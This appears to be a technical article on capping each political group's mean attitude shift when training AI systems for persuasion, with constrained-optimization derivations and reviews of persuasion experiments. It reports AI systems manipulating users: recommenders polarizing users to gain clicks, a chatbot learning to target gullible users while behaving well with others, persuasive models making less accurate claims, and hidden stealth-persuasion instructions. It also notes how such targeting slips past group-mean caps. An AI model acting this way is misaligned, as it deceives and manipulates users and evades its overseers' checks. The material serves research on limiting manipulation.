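# Per-group caps on mean attitude shift as constraints in reward optimization

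## Attitude change as a training reward, and what a cap on each group's shift means

A per-group cap on mean attitude shift limits how far an AI system may move the average opinion of each political group among its users. It matters for systems rewarded in training for changing attitudes, for instance by making supporters of one party less hostile to supporters of the other. Without a cap, a system rewarded only for the average shift over all users can score well by moving one group a great deal and another hardly at all. A designer could also limit the difference between groups, or reward the shift of the group that moves least.

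Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no published system that trains with per-group caps on measured attitude change, and no experiment that tests such caps directly. Anyone judging the idea has to reason from optimization theory, training experiments on other tasks, and persuasion experiments with people.

### Policies, rewards and the measurement of attitudes

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. A reward is a number that scores the reply, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The true score is often slow or expensive to get, for example when it requires surveying each user after each chat. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score. For *The Levers of Political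 Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model that predicts belief change from the conversation so far.

A model that trains hard against a predicted score can drift into strange replies that happen to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Training then maximizes

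average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to where it began.

An attitude-change reward scores a response by how far it moves users' attitudes on a stated scale in a stated direction. This differs from rewarding pleasing or balanced text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, uses a judge model that rates the slant of a response from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and gives the highest reward at 3 and none for unhelpful answers. A response rated 3 could still move one party's supporters by ten points and the other's by none, because the judge rates the text and does not measure readers' attitudes. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, may also differ from rewarding attitude change. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*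 (2026) raises the possibility that one such method does not directly optimize persuasiveness as mean attitude change.

Measuring attitude change takes a scale and a comparison. A common scale for feelings about a party is the "feeling thermometer", from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The comparison is a control group that has no persuasive conversation, or an irrelevant one. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican. These Democrats then rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a bot, a shift of 12.2 points. Another of their studies had no control group, and warmth rose by 4.3 points from before the chat to after it. Some of that rise could have come from answering the question twice.

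The timing of the measurement also matters, because a reward based on attitude change right after the conversation would train a model towards different things than one based on the change a week later. When the same team followed people up, an effect of 0.46 standard deviations right after the chat had shrunk to 0.05 a week later, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Shifts, caps, gap limits and floors

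Write Δ_g for the group mean shift, the average attitude change that the policy causes in group g:

Δ_g = (mean attitude in g after the policy's conversations) − (mean attitude in g under the control condition).

Let p_g be group g's share of users. The total effect is the average of the group shifts, weighted by those shares:

total effect = Σ_g p_g Δ_g.

A plain attitude-change reward, averaged over everyone, maximizes exactly this sum. The rules that might go on top of it are short to state:

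- A **cap** c_g limits the size of the mean shift in group g: |Δ_g| ≤ c_g.
- A **gap limit** ε limits how far two groups' shifts may differ: |Δ_g − Δ_h| ≤ ε.
- A **floor** f_g sets the least a group must move: Δ_g ≥ f_g.

The gap limit closely resembles demographic parity, a condition used in work on fairness. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of it to simulated lending and college admissions, where the expected returns (summed rewards) of any two groups may differ by at most ε. Replacing return with mean attitude shift gives the gap limit above. A policy that moves everybody by 30 points satisfies this limit with a gap of zero, as does a policy that moves nobody.

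The closest published constraint to the cap is "bounded influence". *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under a given policy with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two must stay below a fixed bound at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. The constraint is purely theoretical and does not distinguish between groups, and the paper leaves the size of the budget and the choice of baseline open. It suggests that the right baseline in education might be a human tutor rather than no influence. That choice would change a cap considerably, since a system that moves pupils ten points may move them no further than a teacher would.

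All these rules constrain averages. If half of a group moves up by 20 points and the other half moves down by 20, Δ_g is zero and the group satisfies any cap.

### Which direction counts as up

Treating the groups evenly does not make the system politically neutral, because the same rule has different effects depending on what the attitude scale measures. If the scale measures warmth towards the other party, a positive shift moves Democrats towards Republicans and Republicans towards Democrats, so equal shifts leave the balance between the parties roughly where it was. If it measures support for a tax cut that only one party champions, equal shifts of five points in both groups satisfy any gap limit but move the whole population five points towards that party's programme.

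A cap limits the absolute value of a group's mean shift because shifts can be negative as well as positive. A one-sided rule, Δ_g ≤ 5, would let a policy push a group 20 points the wrong way, as long as another group gained enough to make up for the loss in the averaged reward.

A composite scale can hide which way attitudes moved. Affective polarization is roughly the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other one, so it narrows if people warm to the other party or cool towards their own. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 US adults talked with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. The comparison condition was an agreeing bot from the participant's own party. An agreeing bot from the other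 party cut polarization by 5.29 points, mostly because warmth towards the other party rose by 4.27. A disagreeing bot from the participant's own party cut it by 3.12 points, mainly because warmth towards their own party fell by 2.28.

Both results would increase a reward for "less polarization", but a designer who wanted people to like their opponents more might be unhappy with the second. Kim and colleagues found no matching change in participants' own positions on the issue. So it may be possible to reward warmth towards the other party while putting a separate, tight cap on shifts in policy opinions in either direction.

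### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and omits the KL penalty. Group A makes up 60% of users and group B 40%. The model can use one of three conversational styles and is not given the user's group. Shifts are measured in points of warmth towards the other party.

| Style | Shift in A (Δ_A) | Shift in B (Δ_B) | Total effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
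| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 5 |

Style 1 has the highest plain average, at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 points. Group A contributes 4.8 of those points because it is larger and its attitudes shift more under style 1. With a cap of five points on each group's mean shift, style 2 is the only style the model could use all the time, though a mixture of styles gives a somewhat higher average within the cap.

Uneven responses like these are plausible, though their sizes are somewhat large for some settings. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, the effect of a training method on attitude change depended on participants' initial attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, changing how much hostile political content people saw moved their feelings about the other party by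 only two points out of 100.

The problem with style 1 depends on whether the shift is a benefit or an intrusion. If warmer feelings are good for people, group B gets too little, and the natural remedy is a floor or a gap limit. If an AI system should not influence people's political feelings much, the problem is group A's eight-point shift, and the remedy is a cap. Even treatment and limited influence are often given together as reasons for constraints, but they can conflict. Raising group B's shift to eight points would make treatment even but increase the system's influence.

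### Systems that learn to change their users

Research on recommender systems gives some reason to want limits. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses "user tampering" for cases where a recommender can raise its long-run reward by changing what users want or believe. Its simulated recommender offers 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward from clicks. With a left-wing user, the trained policy first identified the user's leaning, then showed mostly right-wing articles, which made the user more partisan, and in the second half of the run collected clicks on left-wing articles. With right-wing users it did the reverse. A cruder policy without this strategy earned similar rewards, but repeated training kept producing the polarizing one. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the backlash to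 opposing content into their simulated users, so the result shows that a learner will exploit such an effect where it exists, but is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in real people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a method similar to a cap. They estimated how users' preferences would shift under a recommender that picks items at random, called those shifts "safe", and penalized policies for departing from them. In simulation, the penalized policies avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. They acknowledge that any list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method also penalizes harmless influence.

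Language models can do this too, and more selectively. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. A cap on a group's mean shift can miss this kind of targeting. If a policy moves 2% of a group by 50 points and leaves the rest alone, the mean shifts by only one point, well below a cap of five.

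Most of this work treated changing the user as a means to clicks or approval, whereas an attitude-change reward makes it the goal. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) comes close to that case, with one simulated agent trained to polarize users and another to depolarize them. The depolarizing agent sharply narrowed the spread of beliefs, though most users ended up in two clusters on either side of the centre. The further a user had to move, the harder it was to keep them from becoming dissatisfied and leaving.

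### Whether to reward attitude change at all

The argument for rewarding attitude change starts from the fact that these systems affect attitudes anyway. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) criticizes earlier remedies for partisan animosity as indirect, and proposes making its reduction an explicit objective, using scales that social scientists have already vetted. Field evidence suggests this is feasible at some scale. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month experiment during the 2024 US presidential election that randomly assigned 9,386 social media users to a control group or one of five alternative rankings, and reports that polarization fell. People also use some systems because they want to be influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable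 Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples.

But rewarding attitude change raises the question of consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that much AI influence is benign or even beneficial, and treats influence as manipulation when it changes people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns that users may not notice the influence, and cites earlier work in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes even after an explicit warning. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a system's output can count as manipulation when no human intends it. An attitude-change reward largely removes that question, because someone chose the attitude scale and the direction of change.

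A second objection is that a point of warmth earns the same reward whether it came from a correct fact, flattery or a falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A five-point cap limits only the size of the shift, so a model can still earn up to five points through deception.

A cap also doesn't settle how much influence is right. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea now but would be delighted once converted. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, converting him gives a higher total over any horizon longer than two steps. They compared eight objectives meant to handle such cases and found each either too permissive or too cautious. One requires that a person's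 preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system, which is stricter than setting every cap to zero. In most of their examples, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing. A cap above zero is a compromise between that requirement and unlimited influence, and the formalism does not determine what the cap should be.

The caps can also be used without rewarding attitude change. Someone who thinks no company should train a model to change political feelings could still want caps on a model rewarded for being helpful. The caps would then limit attitude change as a side effect, which is closer to what Kanwal and Tran have in mind. Enforcing them would still require measuring each group's attitudes.

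## How far different political groups move in experiments with people

Several experiments measured how far a chatbot moved people who started from different political positions. None trained a model under caps, but the results give some idea of how often a cap on a group's mean shift, or a limit on the gap between groups, would matter. A cap has an effect only if the group would otherwise exceed it, and groups have to move by different amounts for a gap limit to change anything.

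Groups can move unevenly for three reasons. People who already agree with the chatbot have little room to move further. A chatbot may argue better for one side than for the other. And one party's supporters may be easier to persuade than the other's, even when both start equally far from the position argued. Researchers can randomly assign which side a chatbot argues, but not a person's party or starting opinion. A difference between Democrats and Republicans in a single experiment may therefore reflect where the two parties stood on that issue.

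### How much a persuasion reward adds

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are among the largest, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points on average across the conditions.

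The team trained its reward model on 56,283 further conversations. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect on the participant's belief. This selection method, which leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, added 2.32 points to the effect of open-source models. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The selected replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and a smaller share of the claims was accurate.

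For models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The selection rule chose replies only for their persuasiveness and did not limit differences in shift between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the participant, two of which used details such as party affiliation and ideology, and the average gain was only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So far, tailoring looks like a minor source of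 uneven shifts, and most of the unevenness probably comes from people responding differently to similar arguments. A model trained for longer on an attitude-change reward might learn to tailor better than these models did.

### Where people start

In the UK experiments, participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved about 15 points, well above the average of 9.4. This difference alone can create a gap between two parties, even if party has no effect of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents of a policy move 15 points towards it and everyone else moves 5. If 70% of one party and 20% of the other start out opposed, the first party moves 12 points on average and the second moves 7.

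*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a wider contrast on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Among 99 strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Among 209 strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. The other 193 participants, who had no extreme view, heard one side at random. Those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against.

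The figure for strong opponents is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 24 points. The nine-point difference between the two camps is only about twice its standard error. In the peer review file, a referee criticized *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for relying on cells this small. The two camps also heard opposite arguments, so the comparison mixes the effect of their starting positions with the effect of the arguments they heard.

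Political groups can also start with different beliefs about the other party. In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues that had no control group, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans asked a chatbot playing a member of the other party about environmental policy. Before the conversation, Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green consumption by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans' error about Democrats was 0.24. Warmth towards the other party then rose by 0.46 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans, or roughly 5.3 and 3.4 points on the feeling thermometer if ratings varied equally in both parties.

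The most likely explanation is that Democrats had more inaccurate beliefs for the chatbot to correct. Participants whose beliefs became more accurate also warmed more. The Republican chatbot expressed less support for green consumption than real Republicans did, but it was still closer to the truth than what Democrats had assumed. The order could reverse on a topic where Republicans have less accurate beliefs than Democrats.

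In a later experiment by the same team, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot representing the other side, this time about immigration. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death. The chatbot raised the odds of choosing the conversation by 55% among Republicans and by 17% among Democrats. The difference between the parties was not statistically significant, and a choice is a different outcome from a warmth rating. Still, a designer who had concluded from the first study that Democrats are easier to move would find little support for that in the second.

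### Which side the chatbot argues

For their main US experiment, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after talking with a chatbot that promoted one of the two candidates. Everyone had a political conversation, so the results compare either the two chatbots or the same people before and after the conversation.

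Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris when the pro-Harris chatbot discussed policy, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, but other accounts report a smaller shift.

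The regression tables in the paper's supplement support the smaller figure. For conversations about policy, they imply that the two chatbots left opinions about 4.5 points apart among participants one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, and about 3.1 points apart among those one standard deviation closer to Harris. Each difference includes both the shift caused by the chatbot arguing against participants' views and any strengthening of those views by the other chatbot, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as slight. Harris voters therefore probably moved three points or less towards Trump, at least a point less than Trump voters moved towards Harris.

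The gap between the groups is larger when only one of the chatbots is used. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by almost four points and Harris voters very little. A five-point cap on each group's shift would have allowed this, but a two-point limit on the gap between groups would probably have ruled it out, because any system that argues for one candidate mainly moves the other candidate's supporters.

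The Canadian and Polish experiments show little difference by side. In Canada (1,530 participants), the chatbot for the Liberal leader Mark Carney moved opinion 4.6 points in his favour, and the chatbot for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre moved it 5.2 points in his. In Poland (2,118 participants), the chatbots for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki each moved opinion about 5.2 points. These figures average everyone who talked to the standard version of each chatbot, including people who already supported its candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the shift reached up to 10 points among opposition supporters. The American asymmetry may therefore have more to do with those two candidates, or with the arguments the model could make for them, than with left and right in general.

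Lin and colleagues also tested versions of the chatbots that had to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Nawrocki version had almost no effect on average, at 0.4 points, but Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent.

Attitude shifts of the same size can come from arguments that differ in quality. Nature Asia notes that the chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the chatbots were instructed to stick to facts.

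### Whether party itself matters

Few of the experiments give good evidence that one party's supporters are easier to move than the other's when starting opinions and arguments are comparable. Turnout allows one of the fairer comparisons, because each chatbot tried to get its own candidate's supporters to vote. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Both effects were larger among people who had not already said they were 100% certain to vote.

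A cap that covers only shifts in candidate preference would miss the chatbots' effect on turnout. Each chatbot changed the opinions of the opposing camp and the turnout of its own camp. Its effect on stated vote choice was about the same in both camps, although its effect on candidate preference differed.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how persuasive a chatbot is when people think it favours the opposing party. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86, or 28% less, among those who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's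 chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

The fall of 1.20 may overstate the persuasion, because the experiment included only people who had agreed with the belief at least moderately, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. The comparison between the warned and unwarned groups does not have this problem. The warnings suggesting that the chatbot opposed them affected Democrats somewhat more than Republicans, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.40).

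Even without a warning, however, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If a public campaign convinced only one party that an assistant was biased against it, the same replies might move that party about a quarter less than before. The gap between the two parties' attitude shifts would widen without any change to the model. To get back within a limit on that gap, the developer would have to make the model more persuasive to the suspicious party or less persuasive to the other.

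The chatbot's party label can similarly create a gap between groups. Kim and colleagues found that agreeing chatbots reduced affective polarization more when they posed as members of the other party. If a company gave every user the same agreeing chatbot, posing as a Republican, and the average effect held in both parties, affective polarization would fall about five points more among Democrats than among Republicans. The gap might not last, since the differences in affective polarization between the experiment's conditions were no longer significant a month later.

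### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

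For 1,422 participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was supposed to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

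Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. These shifts equal 0.05 and 0.49 points on the original five-point answer scale, or about 1 and 12 points when rescaled to 100. A hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month would have changed by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the difference arose because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of just 0.068 standard deviations for participants who received at least one persuasive message because of the hidden instruction,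 still far below the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Whether supporters or opponents of basic income moved more depended on the method. Under stealth persuasion, opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. In the open conversation, opponents moved 0.22 and supporters 0.42. Velez and colleagues ran these comparisons after seeing the data, and the stealth figures are too small to support strong conclusions on their own.

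Opponents appeared to move more than supporters under stealth persuasion, which fits with how the assistant delivered its arguments. It could bring up arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, so participants who heard the case for it had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning the policy, compared with 1.8 for those who heard the case against. The arguments against also tended to begin by acknowledging the policy's benefits. When everyone had a full conversation, supporters were easier to move. A designer who measured only the stealth version would therefore have tightened the cap on opponents instead of supporters.

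The chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so their shifts would partly cancel out in a party's average. If 60% of a party supported the policy, 40% opposed it, and both groups moved as they did in the open conversation, the party's average support would fall by only 0.16 standard deviations, less than half the shift among supporters.

### When a cap would bind

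The table compares several of these shifts with a cap of five points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things and some of the figures lack a control group.

| Experiment | People | Shift (points) | Over a five-point cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | All participants | 9.4 | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Those who disagreed at first | about 15 | Yes |
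| Lin and colleagues, ballot measure | Strong opponents | 14.8 | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, ballot measure | Strong supporters | 5.6 | Narrowly |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Trump voters, pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 | No |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats | about 5.3 | Narrowly |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Republicans | about 3.4 | No |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | All participants | about 12 | Yes |
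| Velez and colleagues, stealth | All participants | about 1 | No |

A five-point cap would often bind on a chatbot that argues openly about a policy, but seldom on one that argues about well-known presidential candidates or mentions politics only in passing. Warmth towards the other party typically shifts by close to five points, so small differences between groups would determine which group's cap binds.

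Most of these chatbots worked from written instructions, and optimizing for attitude change should produce larger shifts. This matters because a cap binds if the best available policy would exceed it. The small Llama model, for example, shifted attitudes by about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 points when the reward model selected its replies, so it would have exceeded an eight-point cap only with the reward model.

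The delay before measurement can matter as much as the size of the cap. In the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. If the same rate applied to all conditions, the average shift of 9.4 points would shrink to between 3 and 4 points, which is under a five-point cap. The shift among people who initially disagreed would still be 5 or 6 points, slightly over the cap. A designer who measured a month later would therefore find that the cap mainly constrains groups with many initial opponents.

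The result also depends on whom the average includes. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If 5% of a group had an open conversation that moved them 12 points and nobody else moved, the group's mean shift would be 0.6 points. The mean shift among just the members who had such a conversation would be 12 points, and a five-point cap would bind.

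## Enforcing caps with one multiplier per group

The usual way to enforce a cap is to penalize the model for shifting a group's mean attitude, and to adjust the penalty during training until the shift meets the group's cap.

Researchers often write such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, an agent's actions move it between states and earn rewards. The constrained version adds costs and limits their expected totals. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes such a limit as one of the most popular ways to write a safety requirement. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the attitude change is the reward at the end. A cap on a group's mean shift fits this form because a mean is an expected value.

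### From caps to a single reward

The derivation is shorter if a whole conversation counts as one response y and all users open with the same message. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and d_g(y) for the mean shift that y causes in group g. A common policy, which does not see the user's group, then has Δ_g = Σ_y π(y) d_g(y). The problem is to

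maximize Σ_g p_g Δ_g − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to Δ_g ≤ c_g for every group g.

The full cap, |Δ_g| ≤ c_g, adds the condition −Δ_g ≤ c_g. This condition has its own multiplier and matters only if the policy shifts a group's mean attitude far in the wrong direction.

The Lagrangian turns the limits into charges. For each group, it subtracts a multiplier λ_g ≥ 0 times the amount by which the shift exceeds the cap:

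L(π, λ) = Σ_g p_g Δ_g − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − Σ_g λ_g (Δ_g − c_g)

= Σ_g (p_g − λ_g) Δ_g − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ_g λ_g c_g.

A cap changes what each point of movement in group g adds to the objective from p_g to p_g − λ_g, where λ_g is the group's multiplier. The remaining term, the sum of each multiplier times its cap, does not depend on the policy, so for fixed multipliers the problem is ordinary training with the reward Σ_g (p_g − λ_g) d_g(y).

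Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives the best policy for those multipliers:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(Σ_g (p_g − λ_g) d_g(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the same formula for language models with several safety constraints. A cap thus works by lowering the weight on its group.

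Substituting π_λ into L leaves a function of the multipliers alone, the dual function:

D(λ) = β log Σ_y π₀(y) exp(Σ_g (p_g − λ_g) d_g(y) / β) + Σ_g λ_g c_g.

Its slope in λ_g is c_g − Δ_g, so minimizing it by gradient descent with step size η gives the update

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η (Δ_g − c_g)).

Each group's multiplier rises while the group's shift exceeds the cap and falls while the shift is below it. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers, measuring each group's shift, and updating the multipliers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that many alignment methods follow this pattern and differ mainly in how thoroughly they train the policy between updates. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) also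 rescales the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward sum to one, which allows one constraint to dominate training without destabilizing it.

The dual function depends only on the starting model's responses, so Huang and colleagues sample and score those responses, solve for the multipliers, and then train the model once. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, skip the training and use the adjusted reward to choose among sampled replies. In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues already chose each reply by its predicted effect. One could cap that system by instead choosing the reply with the highest Σ_g (p_g − λ_g) d_g(y), with a reward model for each group. But Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee covers choices between complete responses, so choosing turn by turn in a long conversation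 would only approximate the cap.

### The example with a cap of five points

In the earlier example, the three styles move groups A and B (60% and 40% of users) by 8 and 1, 4 and 4, and 1 and 6 points. With a cap of five points on each group and no KL penalty, the best common policy uses style 1 a quarter of the time and style 2 otherwise:

Δ_A = 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5

Δ_B = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25

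total effect = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.25 = 4.3.

Group B stays below its cap, so λ_B is zero; *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) states the same rule for constraints with room to spare. A policy that mixes styles 1 and 2 can be optimal only if the two score equally:

8 (0.6 − λ_A) + 0.4 × 1 = 4 (0.6 − λ_A) + 0.4 × 4.

This gives λ_A = 0.3. Styles 1 and 2 then both score 2.8, and style 3 scores 2.7. Adding the constant λ_A c_A = 1.5 to the highest score gives a maximum Lagrangian of 4.3, which equals the mixture's total effect. No policy within the caps can have a larger total effect, because its total effect is at most its Lagrangian, which is at most 4.3.

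The multiplier also measures how much the total effect rises for each point added to a group's cap. If A's cap rises from 5 to 6, the policy can use style 1 half the time. A then moves 6 points, B moves 2.5, and the total effect rises by 0.3 to 4.6. The extra point in A adds 0.6 to the total effect, but using style 1 more and style 2 less reduces B's shift by 0.75 points, which subtracts 0.3.

The multiplier depends on the cap. When the cap is just below four points, the multiplier is one-third, because the policy has to replace some of style 2 with style 3. When the cap is above eight, the multiplier is zero, because even constant use of style 1 stays within the cap. A designer can compare multipliers to see which cap reduces the total effect most.

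A KL penalty spreads the solution over more styles. If the starting model uses the three styles equally often and β is 1, training without caps moves A by 6.6 points. With the caps, the policy uses the styles about 43%, 33% and 24% of the time, A moves exactly five points, and λ_A is about 0.23.

### When a group's weight turns negative

If λ_A exceeds p_A, group A's weight becomes negative, and the objective penalizes responses that move A. If only A's cap binds, this happens when a policy trained solely to move B would still push A past its cap.

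Suppose style 3 is unavailable, the model can also use a neutral style that moves nobody, and A's cap is two points. Style 2 is now the only good way to move B, and it moves A just as far. The best policy uses style 2 half the time and the neutral style otherwise, which moves both groups two points. For these styles to tie, 4 (0.6 − λ_A) + 1.6 must equal zero, so λ_A is 1 and the weight on A is −0.4. λ_A is this large because relaxing A's cap by one point allows both groups to move one point further.

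A group-aware policy avoids this coupling by answering each group differently. Each group then has its own problem, with the solution

π_g(y) = π₀(y) exp((1 − λ_g / p_g) d_g(y) / β) / Z_g.

When λ_g equals p_g, the exponent is zero and the model answers group g exactly as the starting model would. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising a cost's multiplier never raises the expected cost, so here raising λ_g never raises Δ_g. If the starting model meets the cap, a multiplier of at most p_g is therefore enough, and the weight never has to be negative.

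If the starting model already exceeds the cap in some group, training must make it less persuasive to that group to meet the cap, even with a group-aware policy. For example, if the small Llama model's six-point effect held in a group, a five-point cap would require reducing that effect by at least one point.

Most chatbots fall between these cases, because users' messages partly reveal their politics. Let p_g(x) be group g's share of the users who send message x. The weight on g in replies to that message is p_g(x)(1 − λ_g / p_g). If the message carries no information about the group, this equals p_g − λ_g, as for a common policy. If the message fully reveals that the user is in g, it equals 1 − λ_g / p_g, as for a group-aware policy.

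A limit on the gap between groups links them again even when each has its own policy, because the limit's multiplier lowers the weight on the group that has moved further and raises the weight on the other by the same amount. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines separate policies with such limits, writing the largest allowed gap as a set of inequalities between pairs of groups.

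### Why suitable multipliers exist

For any multipliers, D(λ) is at least as large as the best value that a policy can reach within the caps. Strong duality means that the smallest value of D equals that best value, so replacing the caps with penalties at the minimizing multipliers leaves the best value unchanged. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this for constrained Markov decision processes in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

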